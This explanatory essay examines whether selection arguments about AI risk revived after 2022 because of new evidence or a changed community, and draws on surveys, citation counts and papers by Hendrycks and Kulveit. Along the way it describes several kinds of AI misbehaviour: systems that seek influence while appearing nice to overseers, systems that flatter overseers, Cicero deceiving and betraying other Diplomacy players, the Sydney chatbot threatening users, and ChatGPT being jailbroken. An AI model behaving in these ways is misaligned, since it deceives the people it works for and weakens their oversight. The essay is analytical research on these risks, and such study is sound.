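# Why selection arguments about AI risk came back after 2022: new evidence or a changed AI safety community

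## What are selection arguments, and how could we tell why they came back?

Selection arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) are arguments that competition among many AI systems and their developers will favour traits that spread well, including some that reduce human control. They belong to the study of AI risk, in which researchers ask whether advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The name comes from natural selection in biology, in which some animals leave more surviving offspring than others and the population comes to resemble them over many generations, without anyone planning it.

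For most of the field's short history, its members worried mainly about the single-takeover scenario, in which one AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) centres its account of the years after 2000 on Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described a "default scenario" in which the first self-improving AI would have almost absolute power over the world. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a much wider public.

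Selection arguments have gained ground since 2023. Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* appeared that year, and *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, followed in January 2025. This revival has three parts that can change independently: attention (how much people discuss the arguments), credence (how confident people are in them) and standing (the money, venues and institutions behind them). For example, an argument can be widely discussed without persuading anyone.

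Selection arguments may have come back because of new evidence, or because the AI safety community, the loose network of researchers, funders and writers who work on these risks, came to include different people with different influences. To tell these explanations apart, we need a fairly exact idea of what the arguments are.

### The argument in steps

In its general form the argument runs like this:

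1. Many AI systems are in use at the same time, and they differ: in price, in how often they ask permission, in what they do when a user is wrong.
2. New systems resemble older ones, because developers reuse code, data and trained networks and imitate their rivals' products.
3. Some systems spread more than others. Customers buy more of them, companies give them more work, and other developers copy them.
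4. So the traits behind that success become more common, whether or not anyone wants them.
5. Some of those traits reduce human control. A system that acts without waiting for approval gets more done than one that waits, and a system that tells its overseers what they like to hear may outlast a candid one.
6. Unless people counteract the process, by law, by agreement or by buying differently, human control shrinks.

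The first three steps restate conditions from evolutionary biology. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles: individuals in a population differ (variation), different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents' contribution to future generations correlates with their offspring's (fitness is heritable). While all three hold, the population will change. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

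Lewontin's conditions apply easily to software because they are so general. They require only a correlation between parents and offspring, which could come from genes or from culture. They also don't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Similarly, the mix of AI systems can shift without one system driving its rivals off the market.

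The three conditions do not determine the direction of change, however. Lewontin described experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA molecules multiply in a test tube with the enzyme that copies them. When the mixture contained a chemical that hindered copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, starting from equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber the original by about 1,400 to 1 after 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute, so the mutant's advantage depended on its surroundings. For AI, the surroundings are customers, managers, regulators and competing firms. If they reward systems that ask before acting, the same three conditions make asking more common.

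So the argument depends mostly on step 5, and someone can accept steps 1 to 4 and still reject the conclusion. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, raise one such objection, that AI might also make competition less destructive. Their example is an arms race. Racing makes sense only if the rivals are somewhat unsure who will win, so AI that gave each side better information about its position could slow the race.

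### AI systems, firms and ideas

Writers have applied this reasoning to at least three kinds of thing that spread, and the dangers are not the same.

The most literal version is population-level selection, the term used here for differences in how widely whole AI systems are copied, deployed or imitated. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a danger of this type in *What failure looks like* (2019). Developers search through a huge number of possible policies (ways for a system to behave) and keep those that perform well. A policy aimed at gaining influence for itself would also perform well, since good performance is how a system gains influence. If people then hand more responsibility to the systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for an influence-seeker. Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often developers would run into such policies, but he gave a reason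 for some comfort. Developers modify successful policies a little at a time, so they might arrive at systems that roughly do the right thing before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated enough to give a system an advantage.

In the second version, the competitors are firms and states. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, told the story of a "production web". Companies adopt software that does most of a manager's job, and companies that hold back fall behind. The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another, replace their remaining staff and work too fast for regulators to follow. By the time people agree that the firms' objectives are bad for humans, they depend on the firms too heavily to stop them, and the machines eventually use up resources that humans need to live. Critch then changed the details. In one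 retelling, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate too, and countries with strict rules either relax them or lose importance. The ending stays the same because, he argued, the pressure to produce causes it, whoever carries out each step.

In this version, no AI system has to scheme, and each might do exactly what its owner asks. Competition drives out firms that keep humans in charge, so the remedy is different. Critch thought that systems with strong preferences against pushing humans aside would help, as would reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level, and he suspected that both were necessary.

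The third version concerns ideas and culture. Beliefs, habits and norms also vary, pass from one mind to another and differ in how well they spread. Until recently they spread only through human minds, so an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to die out, though not always before doing serious harm. If AI systems write, select and read much of what circulates, ideas can spread without being good for people. When a reader of *What failure looks like* suggested AI-powered "memetic warfare", a contest of manipulative ideas that leaves everyone effectively insane, Christiano treated it as a different problem from his own.

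Evidence for one version may not support another, because one level of selection can favour a trait that another works against. Lewontin's example is an abnormal particle in the cells of the mould *Aspergillus*, which displaces the normal particles but kills any cell that contains no normal ones. Selection among particles favours the abnormal kind, but selection among organisms works against it. Similarly, a trait that helps an AI system spread through a company's departments could bankrupt the company.

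Selection arguments are often confused with another argument that draws on evolution. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers inside one network until its outputs score well. Yudkowsky and others have compared this process to human evolution. Natural selection favored our ancestors only for reproducing, yet people ended up wanting many other things, and they use contraception. A model trained towards one goal might likewise end up with another. Critics reply that training shapes a network far more directly than evolution shaped brains. This training analogy is about what forms inside a single model, so it would apply even if there were only one AI. Selection arguments apply only to a population of AIs, and they could hold even if every model came out of training as its developers intended, because different developers intend different things.

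These arguments overlap somewhat. Christiano thought his concern applied whether the trial and error took place inside one computer or across a whole economy. But asking what gets copied usually shows which argument a writer is making.

### The argument before 2022

These arguments were not new in 2023. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler suggested that usefulness to humans does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) raised the possibility that unguided evolution would eliminate the kinds of beings whose lives we value. Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) described races to the bottom, in which each competitor sacrifices something it values for an advantage that disappears once the others do the same. In 2019, Christiano discussed influence-seeking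 patterns in the context of modern machine learning and remarked that none of his concerns were novel. In 2021, Critch extended the argument about competitive pressure to automated firms and credited half a dozen earlier writers.

Alexander's argument also drew an objection within days. In *Moloch*, Armstrong (2014) wrote that a process that optimises hard for one thing doesn't have to sacrifice everything else, and that better information can prevent some of the damage, for instance when customers learn how a company treats its workers and buy elsewhere.

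The revival cannot have come from a change in the argument's basic logic, because anyone in the field could have read it years earlier. It could have come from a change in the evidence for the argument's premises, the number of people who had encountered the argument, or the weight they gave to those who made it.

Such a change has happened before. Tom Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined an earlier one in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*. Early arguments, especially those in *Superintelligence*, depended on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Other people in the same community later gave quite different reasons for working on the problem.

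### Credence and likelihood ratios

Putting numbers on belief helps us judge how much an observation should have mattered. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability, such as 10% that it will rain tomorrow. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation bears on a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

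The two fit together in a simple rule, which is easiest to state in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks a selection argument has a 10% chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then learns something that is three times as likely if the argument is right as if it is wrong. Her odds should rise to 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance. If the observation had been equally likely either way, she should have stayed at 10%, however vivid or alarming the news was.

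That last case matters a lot here, because many observations fit a selection argument but barely support it, since they would probably have turned up anyway. For example, companies adopt AI where it saves money, and they would do so whether or not competition was going to lead to humans losing control.

The republication of an old argument has a likelihood ratio near 1, since people often publish bad arguments. But even if Butler had most of the argument in 1863, someone reading it for the first time may see a consequence of things she already knew, and she can reasonably change her mind without learning any new fact about the world.

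### Four tests

If evidence drove the revival, there should be a datable observation near its start, and confidence in selection arguments should have risen after that date. This test is easy to run, but people can easily read too much into the result. So much happened in AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 that almost any change of opinion in 2023 came after many possible causes. The test is therefore better at ruling out causes than at confirming them. For example, an experiment or a new source of funding from 2025 cannot explain a rise in confidence that had already happened in 2023.

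Sceptics can see the same evidence as believers, so we can also check whether their credence rose. The rule about odds shows how much change to expect. Suppose a believer at 30% and a sceptic at 1% agree that an observation has a likelihood ratio of 3. Both triple their odds, which takes the believer to about 56% and the sceptic to about 3%. A survey that reports only who "agrees" would miss the sceptic's rise of two percentage points. An apparent lack of change among sceptics is therefore weaker evidence of a social cause than it seems, unless someone has measured their credence precisely or asked what they made of the observation.

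A field's average view can rise without anyone in it changing their mind. Suppose 100 researchers have an average credence of 10% in some claim. If 50 more join with an average of 40%, the field's average doubles to 20%. This is a composition effect, a change in the average because different people joined or left. Conversion is a change in the average because existing members changed their minds. Distinguishing the two requires following the same people, through repeated surveys or through what they wrote before and after, because two separate surveys of the field would show only that the average changed. Conversion doesn't prove that evidence persuaded people, since they may also convert to fit in with colleagues. Evidence may also have contributed to a composition effect, if newcomers joined because of something they observed. But if hardly any existing members converted, it is hard to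 argue that the evidence was strong enough to persuade an informed person.

For most explanations, the hardest test is probably selectivity, meaning whether the suspected cause favoured selection arguments over their rivals. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, from 2024, lists the argument from competition alongside nine others. In AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, the most discussed route to extinction is still the one in which AI agents with bad goals take control, and destructive competition is a separate entry. More capable AI, more press coverage and more money for safety research would all tend to increase discussion of every argument on the list. Such causes can explain why people discussed selection arguments more often in absolute terms, but not why those arguments gained on the others. Testing an explanation for that shift requires comparing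 the share of attention, belief or money that went to each argument.

### Social causes and truth

Selection arguments could still be true even if these tests pointed to a social cause. Someone may come to believe in continental drift because she liked the teacher who taught it, and the continents move regardless, but her belief is not further evidence that they do. Similarly, if selection arguments spread because their proponents got jobs and their critics left, their spread is not evidence for them. An outsider should then judge the arguments on the evidence, without considering how many people accept them.

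Lewontin described a similar situation in biology in 1970. Biologists had a great deal of theory about selection acting on molecules, populations, species and other things besides individual organisms, but he found "virtually a complete absence" of direct verification. He thought it remarkable that so many people accepted the idea anyway. He didn't conclude that it was false, though, and the same paper describes genes in mice on which selection acts at three levels at once.

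New evidence and a changed community could also have worked together, in which case neither has a fixed share of the credit. Suppose an observation about competition between companies persuades only people who know some economics, and suppose such people entered the field in 2023. The effect required both the observation and the newcomers, so it makes no sense to attribute 60% of it to one and 40% to the other. Each can also lead to more of the other over time, since a striking result draws in new people, who then get money to look for more results of the same kind. The sensible question about each candidate is how much of the rise would have happened without it.

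## Did belief rise, or only attention?

Selection arguments clearly got more attention after 2022, but it is much less clear that more people came to believe them. The idea that a catastrophe could involve many AI systems already had a good deal of support among researchers in 2020, and nobody seems to have asked the same researchers again to see whether that support grew.

### What researchers believed in 2020

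The best evidence from before the revival comes from Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at the leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or some comparably permanent loss, and to say how likely each of these scenarios was to have been the cause:

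- One AI system with hostile goals takes over (the single-takeover scenario).
- Several AIs, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough, and humans die out or lose all influence.
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the things people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence.
- Developments in AI make a war between humans much worse.
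- Someone deliberately misuses AI.
- Something else happens.

The scenarios about influence-seeking and easy-to-measure goals both come from Christiano's *What failure looks like*.

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and "something else" got 20%. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that no particular scenario had come out ahead.

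Individual respondents spread their probabilities far less evenly across the scenarios than these figures suggest. Nearly two-thirds gave at least three of the scenarios a probability of 10% or less, while every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents also weren't very confident in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

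Two years before ChatGPT, respondents on average gave about 16% to the single-takeover scenario, 16% to influence-seeking AIs and 18% to easy-to-measure goals. The last two, both Christiano's scenarios, together had about twice the support of the first, so the field was not convinced of a single takeover before the revival began.

Some people had also changed their minds by then. In Clarke and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the single-takeover scenario since their first year in the field. They may have misremembered their earlier views. Clarke and colleagues also noted that respondents may have come to think other catastrophes were more likely to happen first, without finding a sudden takeover any less plausible in itself. Still, if most of the field had already moved away from the single-takeover scenario by August 2020, events in 2023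 can't explain that move.

The 34% for Christiano's two scenarios is a rough guide to support for catastrophes with many AIs, but support for selection arguments could have been well below that or even somewhat above it. It could have been lower because the descriptions that respondents read did not mention competition or copying. Someone could choose the influence-seeking scenario because she expected ordinary training to produce an influence-seeking system, which a company would then run in thousands of copies. Her worry would be about what forms inside one model. Support could have been higher because Critch published his story about automated firms in 2021, too late for the list, so anyone who already feared something similar may have put it under "something else".

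### Surveys since 2023

Later surveys had different respondents and different questions. AI Impacts polled AI researchers in 2023. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues reported on a larger survey they ran from University College London in 2024. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field surveyed a much smaller group. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of the field, polled those due to attend.

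| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 of the 2,778 AI researchers in the survey | How likely are future AI advances to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 3,718 of the 4,260 authors of AI papers in the survey | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | Existential risk 3.4%, alignment and control 4.0%, disempowerment 1.0% |
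| Field, published 2025 | 111 AI experts, about 9% of them safety researchers | Do you agree with each of nine statements about AI risk? | 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| Summit, February 2026 | 59 attendees | How likely is human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100? | Median 25%, mean 34% |

None of these questions mentions competition among AI systems, so anyone who wants to know about selection arguments has to look for indirect signs.

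The statement in Field's survey that comes closest to a selection argument is that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. 51% of respondents agreed. But people can agree because of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to stay switched on and gather resources, which doesn't depend on selection. It's also unclear whether most respondents had this reason in mind, since 63% had either never heard of the term or only heard of it.

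Field also tested whether a short passage could change people's minds. Respondents rated the statements, read one of four passages, and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages warned about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story for comparison. Respondents' opinions barely changed. Only 87 people completed this part, divided among the four passages, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Even so, the result gives no reason to think that reading a short argument persuades many experts.

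AI Impacts' median of 5% is a probability, while the 3% from O'Donovan and colleagues is the share of people who named existential risk when they could name only one worry. A researcher who thought AI had a one in five chance of ending humanity could still have written "fake news", because fake news was already happening. Disempowerment came up in 1.0% of answers (about 37). Another 3.2% concerned AI development that puts profit before the public interest. This is closer to Critch's worry about firms, though someone can dislike the profit motive without expecting it to make humans lose control.

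The people at the Summit also rated whether the field should put more or less effort into different areas, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). They most wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize lasting power. It scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more of it. Work on takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, and this slight preference for less came almost entirely from people who expected human-level AI after 2032.

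This is poor evidence for a rise in selection arguments, though it could look like the field's old fear giving way to newer ones. The question was about where the next dollar or researcher should go, so a respondent could think misaligned takeover was the most likely catastrophe and also think that enough people were working on it. The danger that gained most, humans seizing power, is also an old concern. One respondent mentioned competition between companies and countries, but as the reason someone will build superintelligence, which is a different claim from saying that competition determines what the systems are like.

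One critic also objected to the sample, saying that the organisers had partly chosen people who agreed with a particular school of thought. The same critic complained that the organisers had recommended memos that promoted work on human takeover. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

Competition did not stand out among experts' worries in a larger survey either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked the three of 24 AI risks that worried them most for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power, disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities. But the question covered only those years, so an expert who expected competition to erode human control more slowly had little reason to pick it.

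Interviews with safety researchers for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) give a similar picture. The researchers most often described a takeover by unaligned AI, while some put more weight on instability, inequality or gradual disempowerment. The idea of gradual disempowerment therefore had some adherents in the field, apparently a minority, before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper on it.

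### Why the numbers don't form a trend

The 2020 and 2026 surveys are weak evidence that belief rose, because the questions and the groups surveyed differed. Respondents in the 2020 survey gave a median of about 10% for an AI catastrophe, according to Astral Codex Ten, and the Summit's attendees gave 25% in 2026. Clarke and colleagues sent the 2020 survey to researchers across a dozen organisations, whereas the Summit's organisers invited a small group of leaders.

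Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers. The audience's average answer before the event began was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. Part of that gap may be due to changes in the wording and to the two years of AI progress between the surveys, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI and extinction, so it was not a random sample. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, criticized the question itself. He argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking researchers for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat.

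Even a faithful repeat of the 2020 survey would miss small changes. Answers on the single-takeover scenario differed from the mean by an average of 13 percentage points. With that much spread, two surveys of 75 people each could differ by about five points by chance, so a rise from 16% to 20% would be indistinguishable from no rise.

A scenario's share of the total risk also differs from its probability. If a scenario accounts for 16% of a total risk of 10%, its probability is 1.6%. If the total then rises to 25% and the shares stay the same, the scenario's probability rises to 4%, but it is no more likely relative to the other scenarios. A survey would have to ask about both total risk and shares to detect the rise in total risk and show which argument was gaining support over the others.

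Suppose someone did find a large rise, with good samples and identical wording. It could still be a composition effect. If 200 people with an average credence of 40% join a field of 100 whose average is 20%, the new average is

(100 × 20% + 200 × 40%) / 300 ≈ 33%

and nobody has changed their mind. The median could move even further. If everyone in the original group said exactly 20% and every newcomer said exactly 40%, it would double from 20% to 40%.

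A surveyor could separate this from conversion by recording when each respondent joined. If the original 100 still average 20%, there has been no net conversion. If their average has risen to 25%, the field's average is 35%, and some of the 15-point rise is conversion. How much depends on the method of counting, because conversion would have raised the field's average by five points without newcomers, but accounts for less than two points now that the original members are only a third of the field.

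The 2020 survey suggests that a different mix of the same kinds of people wouldn't have changed the field's average view much. Respondents worried slightly more about dangers close to their own work, with policy people giving more weight to war and misuse, and technical people to failures in hard optimisation problems. Astral Codex Ten put the gap at roughly 10% versus 15%. If policy specialists had grown from a third of the field to two-thirds, a gap of that size would have moved the average by less than two percentage points. A change in membership could explain a large rise only if newcomers differed from existing members much more than those members differed from one another.

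The Forecasting Research Institute follows the same panel of scientists, economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters over time. Its paper *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panellists' expectations of AI's impact rose over the nine months to spring 2026. That is decent evidence that informed people were changing their minds about how much AI would matter. But someone who expects AI to matter more has reason to take nearly every argument about AI more seriously, including the argument that it will be very good for us.

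A single survey can't show a change. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, found that work on interactions among many AI agents ranked consistently high, and took this to suggest "growing concern". Concern may well have been growing, but a high ranking in one year fits equally well with concern that had been high for a decade.

### Papers and citations

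Attention is easier to follow than belief because papers have dates. Hendrycks posted *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* on 28 March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, came out in January 2025, and a version of it appeared later that year in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main ones in AI. The paper had 49 citations in April 2026 according to an automated count, a respectable number for a 15-month-old paper, though such counts can be off by a fair amount.

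Citation counts are hard to compare with those from before 2022 because citation databases tend to miss blog posts. Christiano and Critch published their arguments as blog posts, and Clarke and colleagues complained in 2021 that most work on alternatives to the single-takeover scenario existed only in that form. When people started writing the same arguments up as papers, the count would have risen even if the number of readers had stayed the same. Part of the apparent surge is therefore a change of format. That change may have mattered, since academics who would never cite a blog post can cite a paper, but it concerns the arguments' standing rather than the attention they received.

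People who disagree with an argument also cite it, so citations can be evidence of attention without being evidence of belief. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich published a paper in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025 arguing that Hendrycks's case was not compelling as it stood. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) presents gradual disempowerment as a new class of scenario, then criticises two versions of it.

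The literature on evolution proper was still small in late 2026. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) cited four works as examples of warnings that AI systems may evolve in uncontrolled ways, and described the arguments as "largely made in the abstract". Hendrycks was an author of two of the four, and the other two dated from 2026. The list wasn't meant to be complete, but if dozens of researchers had taken up the argument between 2023 and 2025, it would probably have included a few more names.

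### Is evolution still neglected?

Some of the people closest to the subject think selection arguments are still neglected. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI*, which warns about AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution and calls this possibility "underappreciated in debates on AI safety and existential risk". Boudry thinks they exaggerate how close the danger is, but he agrees that it is neglected. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he wrote that the debate about catastrophic AI risk pays "surprisingly little attention" to natural selection, and that most commentators rely on instrumental convergence instead.

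Authors nearly always describe their subject as neglected, so the claim would be weak evidence if only Müller and his colleagues made it. Boudry, a critic, makes it too, which makes the evidence a little stronger, but he has also written a paper on the subject and has his own reasons to want it discussed.

The claim is compatible with a revival. If a subject goes from 1% of a field's discussion to 3%, its share has tripled, but the people who work on it can still fairly complain that it gets little attention. The complaint is also narrower than it first appears, because these writers mean Darwinian evolution, with AI systems as the things that reproduce. Kulveit and colleagues write about the economy, culture and nation-states, so a reader looking for natural selection could easily pass over their paper, even though much of its argument depends on competition.

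But the complaint is evidence against the stronger claim that evolutionary arguments won over most of the field after 2023. If they had, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry would presumably have cited that agreement in *Reply to Boudry* (2026). Instead, they acknowledged that there was no consensus on the risks of evolvable AI and appealed to the "converging 'intuition'" of Hendrycks and their own team. These two opinions were not fully independent, because the team had read Hendrycks and used one of his arguments.

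## What evidence did the papers of 2023 to 2025 offer?

The papers that restated selection arguments between 2023 and 2025 offered little new evidence. Most of their support came from biology, economics and industrial history, and almost all of it was available before ChatGPT. They also cited some recent AI systems, but usually to show what one model could do rather than to show that dangerous models spread further than safe ones.

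### What the papers argued

Hendrycks argued that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition wears down safety measures, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concluded that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. He called behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. By this definition, an AI that automates a job and leaves someone unemployed is often selfish.

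That definition makes the second premise easier to support. But under it, a power loom that put weavers out of work was also selfish, even though power looms never threatened human control of the future. The danger comes from narrower traits, such as deceiving people or being hard to switch off. Evidence that AI replaces workers doesn't show that AI will have those traits.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (June 2023), repeated both premises in a chapter on AI races and included more about how companies behave.

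Kulveit and colleagues argued that humans could permanently lose influence even if AIs aren't selfish. In their account, economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose that reason to serve people, and strikes, boycotts and votes lose force too. As in Critch's story of automated firms, this can happen without any AI disobeying its owner, because institutions that keep relying on people are outcompeted by those that don't. Losing influence in one area also causes losses in others. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying.

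*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), whose 44 authors include Kulveit, is the most cautious of these texts. It listed selection as one of seven factors that could make groups of AI systems fail. It compared the training of a model to the growth of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that decide which organisms survive. The report described training as the most salient pressure on current systems and said that replacement by developers and users "could become more relevant in future". Two years after Hendrycks's paper, it still treated population-level selection largely as a future concern.

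| Text | Main support from biology, economics and history | AI systems observed since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks, March 2023 | Lions and cuckoos; firms that cut corners; web browsers; the move to deep learning | ChatGPT, Cicero |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, June 2023 | Infanticide and deception in nature; automation; Ford, Boeing and Bhopal | Microsoft's Bing chatbot |
| Kulveit and colleagues, January 2025 | Cultural evolution; labour's share of income; oil states | Bing's "Sydney", AI companions |
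| Hammond and colleagues, February 2025 | Evolution of spite and aggression; contests over scarce resources | An experiment with Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini |

### Biology, economics and history

Hendrycks used well-known examples from biology. Male lions kill cubs fathered by other males, which causes about a quarter of cub deaths, and cuckoos trick other birds into raising cuckoo chicks. These examples show that selection can favor violence and deception, which hardly anyone in the field doubted.

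Selection can also reward generosity. Vampire bats, for example, feed hungry members of their group, so Hendrycks had to explain why AIs wouldn't evolve to be kind to us. He answered that cooperation usually needs some return. Animals help those who may help them later, or relatives who carry the same genes, and AIs that far surpass us will have neither reason to help us. This is the most useful part of the biology because it implies that reciprocity gives AI systems a reason to help us as long as they depend on people for money, electricity and repairs.

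His economic argument compares a company that tells its AI never to break the law with one that tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has all the first one's options and more, so it should do at least as well. That is true only if having the extra options does the company no harm. The company may lose customers and insurers once people learn what its AI is willing to do, and it may have to pay heavy fines. Hendrycks and colleagues recognised this when they wrote that such systems win if detection is unlikely or the fines are too small. The outcome should therefore depend on how well the industry is policed.

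Hendrycks and colleagues supported their argument with industrial disasters. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, planned to bring out the Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing rushed out an aircraft to compete with Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. At Bhopal in 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant that had cut maintenance and training as profits fell, and thousands of people died. These cases show that competition can make companies careless, but Hendrycks and colleagues chose them because they went wrong. Hendrycks's own paper also reports that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% over two decades, even though the industry is competitive. A regulator approves every new design in that industry.

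One of his extended examples also counts against his conclusion. Users abandoned Internet Explorer even though Microsoft had made it hard to avoid, and Microsoft then built its next browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome. This selection was fast and non-biological, and it gave people better browsers.

The history of AI is better evidence that competition can select against control. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its programmers could inspect. Developers later moved to deep learning, in which a network finds its own way of solving a problem. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, but nobody can tell from the program why it makes a given move. Developers gave up transparency, which helps humans oversee AI, because the opaque systems performed better. This shift was complete well before 2022, and people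 who worked in AI had lived through it.

Kulveit and colleagues cited figures that support their claim that the economy now depends on humans. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and the share paid to workers has stayed near 60% for over a century. But that share held steady as work was mechanised, which on its own would suggest that displaced workers find other work. To explain why they expected AI to be different, they relied on a 2018 argument by the economists Korinek and Stiglitz that AI could also do the new jobs displaced workers would otherwise take.

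Their closest historical parallel is the "rentier state", a country that lives on oil or similar income and so needs little from its citizens. Such governments tend to answer less to their people, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same. The parallel is good but incomplete. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remains one, so institutions built beforehand can apparently survive the change in revenue. But Norway still needs people to work for its oil company and to serve as police and soldiers, whereas a state with advanced AI might not.

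Little of this was new to the field. *Gradual Disempowerment* lists earlier work going back to Bostrom's 2002 warning that evolution could erode human values. The paper's main addition, connecting economic, cultural and political decline, was a contribution to theory.

### Recent AI systems

Hendrycks's main examples from after 2021 were ChatGPT and Cicero. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb, despite OpenAI's efforts to prevent this. Cicero, which Meta trained to play the board game Diplomacy, would cooperate with a human player and then change its plan and attack. The examples show that developers can't fully predict or control their models and that a model can learn to mislead people. But they would be just as worrying if only one AI existed, and neither system spread because of this behaviour.

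Microsoft's Bing chatbot appears in two of the papers. Hendrycks and colleagues used it as evidence of a race. When it launched in February 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today", and within weeks the chatbot had threatened users. They also quoted an internal email in which a Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. This is the best direct evidence in the four texts that competition affected how a large company thought about safety.

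Kulveit and colleagues treated the same chatbot as an early case of an idea that spreads through machines. It called itself Sydney and had a volatile, sometimes manipulative personality. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Unrelated models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, would then adopt a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. The personality was copied from one AI system to others without any developer wanting it. But Kulveit and colleagues also reported that AI companies now usually adjust their products to keep Sydney out, so developers noticed an unwanted trait and selected against it. People also passed Sydney on because they found it fascinating, so the case doesn't yet show machines spreading an idea among themselves.

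Only one of these examples, an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) that Hammond and colleagues described, reproduces the conditions for selection. Groups of AI agents played a repeated game in which each could gain by being selfish but all did better if they cooperated. Later generations could inherit the strategies of successful players. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. Those on OpenAI's GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and those on Google's Gemini often fell below 60%.

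Hammond and colleagues headed their account "Cooperation Fails to Culturally Evolve among LLM Agents", but that description fits only two of the three models. The result supports the weaker claim that the outcome depends heavily on the agents' initial disposition. Agents played only with others running the same model, so the experiment couldn't show whether Gemini agents would have displaced Claude agents in a mixed group, which is the comparison that matters most for selection arguments. The experiment also came too late to explain the arguments' rise in 2023.

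### What was new by March 2023

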